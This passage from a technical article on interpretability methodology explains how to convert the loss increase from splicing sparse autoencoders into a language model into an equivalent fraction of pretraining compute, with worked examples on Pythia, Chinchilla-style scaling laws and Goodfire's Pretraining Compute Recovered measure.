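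The bypass also passes one extra number per token to the later layers, making 65 in total. To check how much this matters, Delisle and Tan retrained the autoencoders with 63 latents plus the bypass. The new autoencoders kept 99% of the improvement in reconstruction for Qwen, and 68% to 80% for the three other models they tried. Delisle and Tan did not repeat the loss measurement with these autoencoders. Any report of a compute figure with a bypass should mention the extra number, because that part of the activation reaches the model without passing through the dictionary.

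This problem probably affects the GPT-4 figure less, since Gao and colleagues scaled every activation vector to the same length before encoding it. Delisle and Tan found that in OpenAI's GPT-2 autoencoders, which use the same preprocessing, the dominant direction hardly distorted the reconstruction score once they measured it on the scaled vectors. But scaling creates a small bypass, because the natural way to splice in such an autoencoder is to restore each vector's original length afterwards, so the autoencoder never has to reconstruct that length.

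The four Pythia models in the table come from one family, so their increases in loss can be converted into compute, as shown in the next section.

### Splicing several layers at once

All the gaps so far come from one autoencoder at a time, but tracing a computation through many layers requires several at once. Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, tried this on Llama-3.1-8B with publicly released autoencoders, each with 131,072 latents and 50 active per token. These are the losses before they fine-tuned the model to reduce the damage:

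| Layers with an autoencoder | Spliced loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 10, 20, 30 | 3.55 |
| 6, 12, 18, 24, 30 | almost 10 |
| 4, 8, 12, 16, 20, 24, 28 | 7.83 |

A loss of almost 10 nats is worse than that of a model that predicts tokens from their overall frequencies alone. The compute-equivalent fraction would be effectively zero, although each autoencoder may score reasonably well on its own.

The test is harsher because errors compound. Each autoencoder is trained on activations from the unmodified model. When another autoencoder is inserted at an earlier layer, the later one receives input with errors that were absent from its training data, and it may reconstruct that input badly. The layers in between can also amplify the errors. Adding up the loss gaps from separate single-layer tests would miss both effects.

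Seven autoencoders did less damage than five, so the number of autoencoders is not the only thing that matters. The set of seven leaves out layer 30, and autoencoders at late layers did the most damage in GPT-2 small. But the set of three includes layer 30 and did the least damage, so that layer can't be the whole explanation.

Circuit researchers often avoid the problem by adding the reconstruction error back at each layer. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a version of this for transcoders, which are relatives of sparse autoencoders that predict a layer's output from its input. The resulting "replacement model" matches the original exactly on a given prompt because error terms supply whatever the transcoders miss. This is useful for tracing a computation, but it makes the loss gap zero however bad the transcoders are, so one has to remove the error terms to measure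 how much the transcoders capture.

### Sanity checks

A bug in the splicing code can look like a bad autoencoder, so it helps to test the code without one. The simplest test is to overwrite each activation with an exact copy of itself. The loss gap must then be zero, apart from rounding. If the autoencoder needs centred or scaled inputs, the copy should go through those steps and their inverses, since mistakes there are easy to make. Low numerical precision is unlikely to cause a visible gap, since Lieberum and colleagues found a negligible difference between 32-bit and 16-bit arithmetic in Gemma 2.

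The untouched loss should also match a published value for the same model, text and context length, such as about 3.3 nats for GPT-2 small on OpenWebText. A mismatch suggests a problem with the tokenizer, the special tokens or the averaging, and padding is a common cause. If half the positions in the average are padding that both models predict perfectly, the untouched loss and the loss gap will both be half their true size.

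During the dispute over the GPT-2 autoencoders, Bloom checked more informally by generating text with an autoencoder in place. The text seemed about as good as usual, even though the same autoencoders failed badly beyond 128 tokens. Splicing in an exact copy of the activations would not have revealed that failure either, because the splicing code worked correctly. Plotting the loss gap against token position does reveal it and requires no extra model runs.

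## Converting the loss into training compute

Converting a loss gap into compute takes one line of algebra once the reference curve is fixed. The choice of curve matters more, because reasonable choices can give compute fractions that differ by a factor of four for the same gap.

### The formula

Suppose the reference curve is a scaling law for compute-optimal training:

L(C) = E + K C^(−g)

Solving for C gives the compute at which the curve reaches any loss L above the floor:

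C = (K / (L − E))^(1/g)

Let L_u be the untouched loss and d the loss gap, so that the spliced loss is L_u + d. Dividing the compute at the spliced loss by the compute at the untouched loss gives the compute-equivalent fraction F:

F = ((L_u − E) / (L_u − E + d))^(1/g)

K cancels, so we don't need to know its value, which depends on the units of compute and the efficiency of the training recipe. If one lab needs half as much compute as another to reach any given loss, its K is smaller, but the same gap still gives the same fraction. The fraction depends only on the gap d, the exponent g, and the reducible loss R = L_u − E.

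For a gap much smaller than R, the formula simplifies to

F ≈ exp(−d / (gR))

Here gR is the slope of the curve, the amount by which the loss falls when compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). For a model like Chinchilla, with R = 0.16 and g = 0.178, the slope is 0.028 nats. A gap of 0.01 nats then gives a fraction of 71% by the exact formula and 70% by the approximation. A gap of 0.08 nats gives 10% and 6%. The approximation ignores the fact that the curve gets steeper as compute falls, so it gives too low a fraction for large gaps.

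Running the formula backwards shows how small a gap an autoencoder needs for a given fraction:

d = R (F^(−g) − 1)

The table gives this gap in nats, again at g = 0.178.

| Reducible loss of the untouched model | F = 90% | F = 50% | F = 10% | F = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 0.003 | 0.021 | 0.081 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.009 | 0.066 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| 1.0 | 0.019 | 0.13 | 0.51 | 1.27 |

At this exponent, a fraction of 10% means that the autoencoder has increased the loss by about half of the model's reducible loss. A fraction of 90% is a very demanding target for a good model. It requires a gap of 0.003 nats, which is smaller than the standard error of 0.004 nats in the earlier example with 256 documents.

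The formula can fail badly unless L_u and E come from the same kind of text and the same tokenizer. A model tested on easy text may have an untouched loss below 1.82 nats, the refitted Chinchilla floor, which makes R negative and the fraction undefined. If the untouched loss is slightly above the floor, the problem is harder to notice because the formula still returns a number. With L_u = 1.85 and a gap of 0.05 nats, the fraction is 0.4%, which probably reflects the mismatch in text more than the quality of the autoencoder.

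### Choosing a reference curve

Smaller models from the target's own family make a good curve, as the GPT-4 series would have done. The experimenter measures their losses on the text used for splicing and interpolates, with no need to estimate a floor. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used this method for a different purpose. They removed medical text from pretraining data and asked how much compute an ordinary model would need to be equally bad at predicting medical articles. For the ordinary models they trained a compute-optimal series from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and drew straight lines between neighbouring models on a plot of log loss against log compute. If two neighbours have compute C1 and C2 and losses L1 and L2, a loss L between them corresponds to

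ln C = ln C1 + (ln C2 − ln C1) × (ln L1 − ln L) / (ln L1 − ln L2)

The largest filtered model predicted medical text as well as an ordinary model trained with about 1/7,000 as much compute. The series covers only about two orders of magnitude of compute, so this figure presumably comes from extending the line well below the smallest model. This is risky because, as Hoffmann and colleagues found, the relation between compute and the lowest achievable loss bends slightly, so very small models give different projections from larger ones. An estimate of 10% of the target's compute is much safer if the series extends down to that level.

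If the smaller models don't already exist, training four with 1%, 3%, 10% and 30% of the target's compute would take 44% as much compute as training the target. Someone who already knows the spliced loss can save most of this by training only the two models whose losses are likely to fall on either side of it.

A published compute-optimal law is free to use and often the only option for an outsider, but its loss floor was fitted to someone else's data. The Chinchilla constants describe training loss on DeepMind's mixture of web pages, books, news and code. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on a public web dataset and on code from GitHub, and found a similar optimal split between parameters and tokens. This is some evidence that the shape of the law holds on other data, but it doesn't show that the floor does. Code, for instance, is usually easier to predict than prose,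 so its floor is probably lower.

The loss curve can also come from the target model's own training run. The fraction is then how far through training the model was when its loss first fell to the spliced loss. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) defines "Pretraining Compute Recovered" this way. The method matches the data, tokenizer and architecture exactly and needs no other models. Developers usually record the loss during training, but they may have to rerun saved checkpoints on the text used for splicing. Outsiders can use the method only if the developer has released checkpoints.

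Finally, one can compare the spliced model with smaller models trained on the same number of tokens. Some open model families consist of such models. The comparison gives an intuitive answer, such as "as good as a model a fifth of the size", and compute is proportional to size when the token count is fixed. But training every size on the same number of tokens rarely minimizes the compute needed to reach a given loss, so the smaller models may have used more compute than necessary.

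### Using the target's own training run

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account of the own-run method in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They trained language models with removable modules for subjects such as virology and cybersecurity. To express how much ability a model kept or lost when they removed a module, they compared the model's loss with the training curve of a baseline, an ordinary model of the same size. For an autoencoder, the target model is the baseline, and the spliced loss replaces the modular model's loss. The procedure has four steps.

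1. During the baseline's training, measure its loss on held-out text about 100 times, at equal intervals.
2. Fit a curve to these measurements, L(s) = M (s + s0)^(−h), where s is the number of training steps and M, s0 and h are constants. The fit minimises the squared errors in log loss.
3. Invert the curve, s = (M/L)^(1/h) − s0. This converts any loss into a number of baseline steps, its "step-equivalent".
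4. Divide the step-equivalent of the loss in question by the step-equivalent of the baseline's final loss.

Steps can stand in for compute because the model size is fixed, so each step uses the same amount. In an invented example with h = 0.08 and s0 = 1,000, the baseline has a final loss of 2.5 nats and a step-equivalent of 100,000. A spliced loss of 2.6 nats has a step-equivalent of about 60,900, or 61% of the baseline's compute.

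Roland and colleagues fitted a curve with no floor so that they could convert any positive loss, including one lower than the baseline ever reached, as happened with some of their models on a subject. Splicing in an autoencoder nearly always raises the loss, so the equivalent compute normally falls within the recorded run. It may then be simpler to skip the fit and interpolate between the measurements on either side of the spliced loss. Equally spaced measurements work less well for this if the autoencoder is poor. With 100 measurements, the first comes after 1% of training, so a fraction of 2% would depend on the first two or three points. Extra measurements early in the run would fix this.

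The final conversion uses the fitted curve to estimate step counts for both losses, even though the baseline's actual count is known. Roland and colleagues argue that any systematic bias in the fit then cancels in the ratio. It does if the bias multiplies every step count by the same factor, but not if the curve has the wrong slope between the two losses. Using the curve for both losses also ensures that a perfect reconstruction scores 100%.

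Roland and colleagues trained most of their models with three random seeds. They pooled the baseline runs into one curve and based their error ranges on the variation among the other models. They note that these ranges leave out the uncertainty in the baseline. Training an autoencoder with several seeds could give a similar range, but it would also leave out the baseline uncertainty.

### Learning-rate decay

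The own-run method can make an autoencoder look better than it is because of the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model's parameters. A high learning rate speeds up progress but keeps the parameters jumping around, so the loss drops when the rate is lowered. Most developers therefore lower it during training. The traditional schedule follows a cosine curve from a peak near the start to about 10% of the peak at the end. A tenth of the way through such a run, the learning rate is still at about 98% of its peak.

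A checkpoint from that point is therefore an unfinished model. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the Chinchilla paper, reports that such a checkpoint has a higher loss than a separate model trained on the same number of tokens with a schedule of the right length. In the paper's tests, performance was noticeably worse when the schedule was more than 25% longer than the training run. Hoffmann and colleagues think this effect contributed to the advice of Kaplan and colleagues to put most extra compute into larger models and relatively little into more data.

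Using the target's own checkpoints raises an autoencoder's fraction. Suppose the spliced loss is 2.30 nats, and a separate run with 10% of the target's tokens and a fully decayed learning rate would also end at 2.30. The target's checkpoint at 10% might have a loss of 2.38, and the target might not reach 2.30 until 17% of the way through its run. The checkpoints would then give a fraction of 17% instead of 10%. These numbers are invented, but checkpoints generally give a higher fraction when the learning rate falls mainly late in the run.

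The size of the bias depends on the learning rate schedule. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) studies a newer schedule that holds the learning rate constant for most of the run, then lowers it quickly to zero in a "cooldown". On a model with 210 million parameters, a cooldown over the last 20% of training gave almost the same final loss as the best cosine schedule, but the loss stayed higher for most of the run and then fell sharply during the cooldown. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) also reports that the loss improves much faster once the cooldown begins, whereas on a cosine schedule the improvement slows towards the end. It warns that scaling laws fitted to intermediate checkpoints are wrong for this reason.

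This can make the own-run figure nearly meaningless for a good autoencoder. For example, if the cooldown takes up the last 20% of training and lowers the loss by 0.1 nats, every gap below 0.1 nats gives a fraction between 80% and 100%. The same gap might give 10% or 20% on a curve of fully trained models. Developers sometimes also change the training data for the cooldown, and part of the drop is then unrelated to compute.

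If a model was trained at a constant learning rate before its cooldown, one can take a checkpoint saved before the cooldown, run a short cooldown from there, and treat the result as a finished model with a smaller training budget. For example, suppose one makes four such models, with total lengths of 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% of the original run, and the cooldown takes up the last 20% of each model's steps. The extra training equals 15% of the original run, compared with 75% for training all four from scratch. Shorter cooldowns may be enough for long runs. In one experiment with 20 billion tokens, a cooldown over the last 5% of steps nearly matched a full cosine schedule.

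Some developers already make such branches. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes copying the main run whenever the team needed a finished checkpoint, lowering the learning rate to zero on the copy, and letting the original continue. A series of such checkpoints would make a nearly ideal reference curve for an autoencoder trained on the final model.

Cosine runs have no constant phase to branch from, but averaging parameters along the run may help. The 2024 study of schedules also averaged the parameters of the 210-million-parameter model over windows of 500 steps or more. On a cosine run, the averaged intermediate models had largely the same losses as separate, shorter cosine runs. Averaging takes no extra training but requires frequent checkpoints. With a constant learning rate, the averaged models were much better than the raw checkpoints but not as good as models from a proper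 cooldown.

### The Pythia models

Public numbers from the Pythia models allow a real conversion. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on about 300 billion tokens each. All eight use the same tokenizer, and the standard versions were trained on the same text in the same order. Their training compute therefore differs almost entirely because of their size.

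In the table of splice costs by Delisle and Tan, an autoencoder at the middle layer of Pythia-6.9B raises its loss from 2.967 to 3.205 nats. The untouched Pythia-1.4B has a loss of 3.190 on the same text. With the autoencoder in place, the larger model is therefore slightly worse than a model with about a fifth of its parameters:

1.4 / 6.9 ≈ 20%

The figure depends slightly on which parameters one counts. Biderman and colleagues recommend leaving out the embeddings, which gives 1.209 billion and 6.444 billion parameters and a ratio of 19%. The formula C ≈ 6ND adds little error. When Hoffmann and colleagues counted the operations in detail for models from 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, their totals were within 10% of the formula's.

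The spliced loss is slightly higher than Pythia-1.4B's, so the fraction should be slightly lower than 19%. On the log-log plot, a straight line between Pythia-160M and Pythia-1.4B, the models on either side of the spliced loss, gives 18%. Extending the line between Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-6.9B to the spliced loss gives 17%. The true value should lie between these two percentages if the curve flattens steadily with size, as the four measured losses suggest.

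Delisle and Tan also report the loss increases from splicing for two of the smaller models, and the same method works for both. It can't be applied to Pythia-70M, the smallest model in the family, because there is no smaller model to compare it with.

| Target model | Untouched loss | Spliced loss | Compute-equivalent fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 2.967 | 3.205 | 17–18% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 3.190 | 3.298 | 46–66% |
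| Pythia-160M | 3.953 | 4.112 | 61–65% |

The range for Pythia-1.4B is wide because its spliced loss falls in a large gap between measured models on the curve. The next smaller model measured, Pythia-160M, has a fourteenth as many non-embedding parameters. Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B both lie in this gap, and running them on the same text would narrow the range with very little compute. The figure for Pythia-6.9B is tighter only because its spliced loss happened to be close to that of a measured model.

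All of these figures come from the same small sample of 256 passages, with one autoencoder per model. The fraction for Pythia-6.9B would be about 24% if the true gap were 0.05 nats smaller, and between 12% and 15% if it were 0.05 nats larger. The Pythia-70M in the comparison is a slightly different model, trained on deduplicated data, which affects the upper end of the range for Pythia-160M.

This conversion does avoid several problems with a borrowed scaling law. Every model predicted the same tokens, so there is no mismatch in text or tokenizer, and the calculation doesn't need an estimate of the irreducible loss. All the models on the curve had finished training, so their learning rates had decayed.

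One could check the result for Pythia-6.9B against its own training run. Biderman and colleagues released 154 checkpoints of each model, including one for every 2.1 billion tokens, or 0.7% of training. Running them on the Wikipedia passages would show when the model first reached a loss of 3.205 nats. The answer could easily differ from 18%, and the learning rate is only one possible reason.

### How much the curve matters

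The two methods can disagree because extra parameters and extra tokens reduce different parts of the loss. The Chinchilla formula, L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, makes this easy to see. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Consider a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. It saw nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter, compared with 20 for Chinchilla. The formula gives

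L = 1.69 + 0.175 + 0.084 = 1.949 nats

where 0.175 is the penalty for having only 8 billion parameters and 0.084 the penalty for having seen only 15 trillion tokens. Now suppose that an autoencoder adds 0.1 nats, for a spliced loss of 2.049.

On the first curve, the model keeps its 8 billion parameters and trains on fewer tokens. The token penalty has to absorb the whole gap, so it rises from 0.084 to 0.184:

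F = (0.084 / 0.184)^(1/0.28) = 6%

On the second, it keeps its 15 trillion tokens and has fewer parameters, so the parameter penalty rises from 0.175 to 0.275:

F = (0.175 / 0.275)^(1/0.34) = 26%

The third curve is the compute-optimal frontier, which allows both to change. The exponent is g = αβ/(α + β) = 0.154, and the reducible loss rises from 0.259 to 0.359:

F = (0.259 / 0.359)^(1/0.154) = 12%

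The next table shows which models these figures refer to. Compute is in operations.

| Reference curve | Model at the spliced loss | Compute at the spliced loss | Compute at the untouched loss | Fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same size, fewer tokens | 8 billion parameters, 0.91 trillion tokens | 4.4 × 10^22 | 7.2 × 10^23 | 6% |
| Compute-optimal frontier | 10 billion parameters, 0.72 trillion tokens | 4.3 × 10^22 | 3.6 × 10^23 | 12% |
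| Same tokens, fewer parameters | 2.1 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 1.9 × 10^23 | 7.2 × 10^23 | 26% |

The 6% figure applies to separate, shorter runs, because the formula was fit to the final losses of models whose learning-rate schedules matched the length of their training. Using checkpoints from the middle of the actual run would probably give a higher percentage.

In the first two rows, reaching the spliced loss takes almost the same compute, but the fractions differ because of the untouched loss. On the frontier, a 26-billion-parameter model trained on 2.3 trillion tokens would match the 8-billion-parameter model with about half its training compute. Developers often accept this inefficiency because a smaller model takes less compute to run after training.

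The choice of denominator therefore matters. Gao and colleagues refer to the compute "needed to train" a model of comparable loss. One could read this as the lowest compute that reaches the spliced loss, divided by the compute that the target actually used. For the 8-billion-parameter model, that gives 6% instead of 12%. But a perfect autoencoder would then score only 50%, because the frontier reaches the target's original loss with half the compute that the target used. Roland and colleagues avoid this by taking the numerator and denominator from the same curve.

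The three curves disagree much less when the target model is compute-optimal. The 26-billion-parameter model is compute-optimal and has the same untouched loss as the 8-billion-parameter model. For a gap of 0.1 nats, it gets 15% on the curve with fewer tokens, 12% along the frontier and 16% on the curve with fewer parameters. For very small gaps, the curves agree almost exactly. At 0.01 nats, all three give 78% for this model, while the 8-billion-parameter model still gets 67%, 78% and 85%, in the same order.

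This is because slightly more compute lowers a compute-optimal model's loss by the same amount whether it goes into parameters or tokens, so all three curves have the same slope at that point. The 8-billion-parameter model has already gained most of what it can from extra tokens. Its loss falls very slowly at the end of its own run, so even a slightly higher loss corresponds to a much earlier point in that run.

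## Comparing figures across curves, models and methods

The three curves in the last example share one set of fitted constants. Using other published constants can change the fraction more than switching between these curves, and the fraction can differ this much even when every calculation uses the compute-optimal frontier. The disagreement is largest for good models, which are also the ones people most want to understand.

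### The fitted constants

Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0 nats and an autoencoder raises it by 0.1. Hoffmann and colleagues put the floor at 1.693 nats before rounding, with exponents that give g = 0.155. The reducible loss then rises from 0.307 to 0.407 nats:

F = (0.307 / 0.407)^(1/0.155) = 16%

The refit by Besiroglu and colleagues has a floor of 1.817 and g = 0.178:

F = (0.183 / 0.283)^(1/0.178) = 9%

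The law of Kaplan and colleagues has no floor, so the whole loss takes the place of the reducible loss:

F = (2.0 / 2.1)^(1/0.050) = 38%

A fourth set of constants comes from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), which fitted the Chinchilla formula to 54 data points from models trained on C4, a collection of web pages. The fitted curve has a floor of 1.87 nats. The table gives the compute-equivalent fraction for a gap of 0.1 nats on all four curves, at three values of the untouched loss.

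| Source of the constants | Floor | g | Loss 3.0 | Loss 2.5 | Loss 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | none | 0.050 | 52% | 46% | 38% |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 0.155 | 62% | 47% | 16% |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 0.178 | 63% | 46% | 9% |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | 1.87 | 0.176 | 62% | 43% | 4% |

The choice of curve hardly affects the compute estimate at a loss of 2.5 nats, but at 2.0 nats the highest estimate is more than nine times the lowest. The Chinchilla graph that Besiroglu and colleagues used to reconstruct the training runs has a colour scale from 2.00 to 5.00 nats, so a loss of 2.0 is at the edge of the data. Curves that are close together in the middle of the data can still flatten at different rates beyond it.

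The floor affects the fraction more than the exponent does. Replacing only the floor in the Hoffmann constants with the refitted one lowers the fraction from 16% to 6%. Replacing only the exponent raises it from 16% to 21%. The two changes partly cancel, as expected, because both curves have to pass close to the same training runs, so a curve with a higher floor has to fall more steeply.

For the same reason, the floor and the exponent should come from the same fit. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) fitted a curve with a floor to its own training runs and found an exponent of about 0.1, twice that of Kaplan and colleagues. Combining this exponent with Hoffmann's floor gives 6% in the example, but no set of training runs supports that number.

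Even a single fit is consistent with a wide range of figures. Besiroglu and colleagues give their floor a standard error of 0.03 nats. With g fixed, lowering the floor by that amount changes the 9% to 12%, and raising it changes the 9% to 6%. This range probably overstates the uncertainty somewhat, since g would change too. A better method is to resample the training runs, refit the whole curve each time, and convert the gap with each set of constants. Besiroglu and colleagues resampled the runs 4,000 times to get their standard errors, and they released their code.

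The refit is the more trustworthy of the two fits to the Chinchilla runs because it implies that compute-optimal training takes about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues used for Chinchilla. Their own fitted formula implies about 70. The rounding of their published constants makes predictions of a model's loss from its size and data noticeably worse, but it barely affects the conversion here, which starts from a measured loss and gives 16% with or without the rounding.

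The 38% figure is the least credible for a good model because its curve has no loss floor and so flattens too slowly. As loss falls from 2.5 to 2.0 nats, the slope of this curve falls by a fifth, while the slope of the refitted Chinchilla curve falls by almost three quarters.

### Other text and other tokenizers

The 4% from the C4 constants applies to a model whose loss is 2.0 nats on C4. That model would have a different loss on the text behind the Chinchilla constants, so the two sets of constants give estimates of different quantities, and neither estimate is better than the other. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) deals with this by fitting all five constants of the formula separately for each benchmark. Someone measuring an autoencoder could do the same for the text used for splicing if they had a set of trained models to run on it.

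Anyone who has to borrow a curve can quickly check it by finding what size of model it predicts for the original model's loss without the autoencoder. Delisle and Tan measured a loss of 2.884 nats for Gemma-2-9B. According to the refitted Chinchilla constants, a compute-optimal model with that loss has about 290 million parameters and 7 billion tokens of training data. Gemma-2-9B has about thirty times as many parameters. Its loss is high partly because the test used short passages of Wikipedia, which give the model little context. Converting its gap of 0.080 nats on this curve would give an equivalent compute of 67%, but that figure applies to a much smaller model. A curve measured on the same passages would probably give a much lower figure.

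Measuring loss per byte removes one part of the mismatch:

loss per byte = loss per token / average bytes per token

Dividing a model's loss in nats per token by its average number of bytes per token gives nats per byte, and dividing that by ln 2 gives bits per byte. Suppose one model has a loss of 2.2 nats per token and its tokens average 4.4 bytes on the test text, while another has a loss of 2.1 nats per token and its tokens average 4.0 bytes on the same text. The second model has the lower loss per token, but the first predicts the text better because its loss is 0.500 nats per byte, compared with 0.525 for the second.

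Measuring loss per byte is useful when the models on the reference curve have a different tokenizer from the target. All the models still have to predict the same text, preferably with the same amount of preceding text and not just the same number of tokens. If they all share a tokenizer, switching to bytes doesn't change the result, because the gap, the untouched loss and the floor all shrink by the same factor. A floor fitted on web pages still isn't valid for code, since the two also differ in predictability per byte.

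### The same gap on small and large models

The table of constants also shows how much more the same gap costs a good model than a weak one. Rewriting the formula shows why:

F = (1 + d/R)^(−1/g)

The fraction depends only on the ratio d/R, where d is the gap and R is the reducible loss. On the Hoffmann curve, a gap of 0.1 nats is 8% of the reducible loss for a model with a loss of 3.0 and 33% for a model with a loss of 2.0. That gap gives the better model a fraction of 16%, and an autoencoder on the worse model would have to add 0.43 nats to reach the same fraction.

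The Pythia models show the same pattern without any fitted floor. If we interpolate between models as in the previous section, using the untouched losses that Delisle and Tan measured, a gap of exactly 0.1 nats would give a compute fraction of 73–76% for Pythia-160M, 49–68% for Pythia-1.4B and at most 47% for Pythia-6.9B.

Equal gaps on two models are therefore poor evidence that two autoencoders are equally good. Delisle and Tan trained autoencoders on GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-9B with the same recipe and found almost identical gaps of 0.081 and 0.080 nats. Gemma is a far better model, so the same gap presumably corresponds to losing a larger share of its pretraining compute. A precise comparison isn't possible because the tokenizers differ and neither model has a reference curve on those passages.

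To keep the compute fraction constant on the Hoffmann curve, the loss gap has to shrink by a factor of 4.3 as the model's loss falls from 3.0 to 2.0. A method developed on small models is therefore getting worse by this measure if its gap stays at 0.1 nats on larger, better models, even though a graph of loss gaps would show a flat line.

Reporting the gap as a percentage of the loss corrects for only a little of this. *MetaSAEs* (2026) reports that an ordinary autoencoder raised the loss by 0.087 nats, or 2.5%, from a baseline of 3.47. On a curve with no floor, a 2.5% increase corresponds to 61% of the original pretraining compute for every model. On the refitted Chinchilla curve, it corresponds to 75% at a loss of 3.47 but only 26% at a loss of 2.0. These conversions are illustrative, since neither curve comes from that model's text.

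Other measures of damage to the model's output have a similar problem. In a 2024 online discussion of autoencoder errors, one participant suggested using the KL divergence, which measures how far the spliced model's predicted probabilities are from the original's. Another replied that the same divergence probably means far more lost structure in GPT-4 than in GPT-2. If 95% of GPT-4's internal circuits were destroyed, the rest might still get most common predictions roughly right.

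### Rankings

On a single model, the conversion preserves the order of two autoencoders, because a higher spliced loss always corresponds to less compute. In *MetaSAEs*, a second autoencoder, trained with a penalty intended to make each latent harder to break down into others, raised the loss by 3.1%. The ordinary autoencoder's equivalent compute is 75%, compared with 70% for the second, on the refitted Chinchilla curve, and 61% compared with 54% on the curve without a floor. A difference between two loss gaps that is within the noise remains within the noise after conversion.

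When results are averaged over several models, the ranking of two methods can depend on whether the gap is measured in nats or in compute. Suppose method A has gaps of 0.20 nats on a model with a loss of 3.0 and 0.03 nats on a model with a loss of 2.0, and method B has gaps of 0.10 nats on both. Method B looks better in nats, with an average gap of 0.10 against 0.115. On the Hoffmann curve, the compute fractions are 40% and 55% for method A and 62% and 16% for method B, so A looks better in compute, with an average of 47% against 39%. A paper that tests on several models should therefore report the result for each model separately.

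This could matter for *SharedSAE* (2026), which trains one dictionary for several language models. It reports loss recovered for each model on a scale where replacing activations with their average scores zero. This scale has no fixed relation to the compute needed to reverse the increase in loss.

### Estimates since the GPT-4 result

In 2024, the interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq guessed that splicing most autoencoders into a model's residual stream reduces its performance to that of a model trained with 1% to 10% of the compute, or less. Bushnaq made this rough estimate by extrapolating along Chinchilla curves for compute-optimal training. The best result Bushnaq knew of was OpenAI's 10% for GPT-4, and a figure as high as 50% would have been a surprise, except on a model too small and weak to have much performance to lose. Bushnaq also said that most papers did not report results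 that were easy to convert, so the estimate is not a survey of measured values.

On the refitted Chinchilla curve, the guessed fractions of 10% and 1% correspond to gaps of 0.09 and 0.23 nats for a model with a loss of 2.0 nats. Many autoencoders have gaps of that size. For a model with a loss of 3.0 nats, the gaps are 0.60 and 1.5 nats, which would be very poor results for a single autoencoder. The estimate is therefore plausible for good models and probably too pessimistic for small ones. In the Pythia conversions in the previous section, only the autoencoder on the largest model, Pythia-6.9B, came close to Bushnaq's range, and those autoencoders had the advantage of being tested on the kind of text they were trained on.

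Very few papers have published a compute figure since. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) repeats the 10% figure for GPT-4 as a reason for concern about accuracy, but gives no other example. Most work still uses older measures. For example, *Aligned Training* (2026), which tests a new training method on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, reports loss recovered against zero-ablation.

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) study models that contain a layer of named concepts from the start of training, so there is no original model to splice an approximation into. They instead compared scaling laws for models trained with and without the layer, over three orders of magnitude of compute. They describe the penalty from the concept layer as a small offset that stays fixed with scale. This offset measures the effect of training an interpretable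 model, whereas the compute-equivalent fraction measures how much of an existing model an approximation preserves, so a good result on one is not evidence of a good result on the other.

Madsen and colleagues extrapolated a scaling law from smaller models and predicted the loss of their 8-billion-parameter model to within 0.11 nats. That is good accuracy for planning a training run, but the error is larger than the loss gap of several of the autoencoders in Delisle and Tan's table. An error of that size between the curve and a measured loss could hide the autoencoder's effect. The 8-billion-parameter model generates text by filling in masked tokens, so the error for an ordinary language model may differ.

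### Goodfire's Pretraining Compute Recovered

The most detailed compute figures come from a 2026 paper by the interpretability company Goodfire, with Bushnaq as one of its first authors. The paper's measure, Pretraining Compute Recovered, uses the target model's own training run as the reference curve.

The target is a transformer with four layers and 67 million parameters, 28 million of them outside the embeddings. Bushnaq and colleagues trained it on part of the Pile for 100,000 steps. Each step used 1,024 sequences of 512 tokens, so the run covered about 52 billion tokens. The final loss was 2.71 nats.

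Their method splits up the model's weights instead of its activations. It approximates each of 24 weight matrices as a sum of matrices called subcomponents, each the product of one column vector and one row vector. A second network estimates how necessary each subcomponent is at each token, from 0 to 1. About 10,000 of the 38,912 subcomponents ended up in use, and an average of 205 scored above zero at a given token. The subcomponents don't add up exactly to the original weights, and the tests below leave out the remainder.

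Bushnaq and colleagues tested the decomposition by running the model with each subcomponent multiplied by a strength between 0 and 1. The table gives the results for each way of setting the strengths.

| Strength of the subcomponents | Loss | Loss gap | Compute recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no decomposition | 2.71 | 0 | 100% |
| All at 1 | 2.72 | 0.01 | 82.4% |
| Random, between the importance and 1 | 2.84 | 0.13 | 26.9% |
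| 1 if importance is above 0, otherwise 0 | 2.94 | 0.23 | 11.8% |
| 1 if importance is above 0.1, otherwise 0 | 2.95 | 0.24 | 11.3% |
| Equal to the importance | 2.99 | 0.28 | 9.4% |
| 1 if importance is above 0.5, otherwise 0 | 3.02 | 0.31 | 8.0% |

The 82.4% was measured with every subcomponent switched on at every token, so it shows only that the remainder matters little and is not evidence of a good sparse description. It also shows how sensitive the measure is near the top of the scale, where a loss gap of about 0.01 nats reduces the equivalent compute by almost a fifth. The published losses are given to two decimal places, so the true gap could be anywhere from almost nothing to 0.02 nats.

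The random strengths are not a sparse description either, because a subcomponent with zero importance still gets a strength of 0.5 on average, so much of the supposedly unnecessary computation still takes place. This test checks whether those subcomponents are unnecessary. If they are, varying their strengths should do no harm. The fourth row is the closest match to splicing in a sparse autoencoder. It keeps the about 205 subcomponents with nonzero importance, removes the rest, and scores 11.8%.

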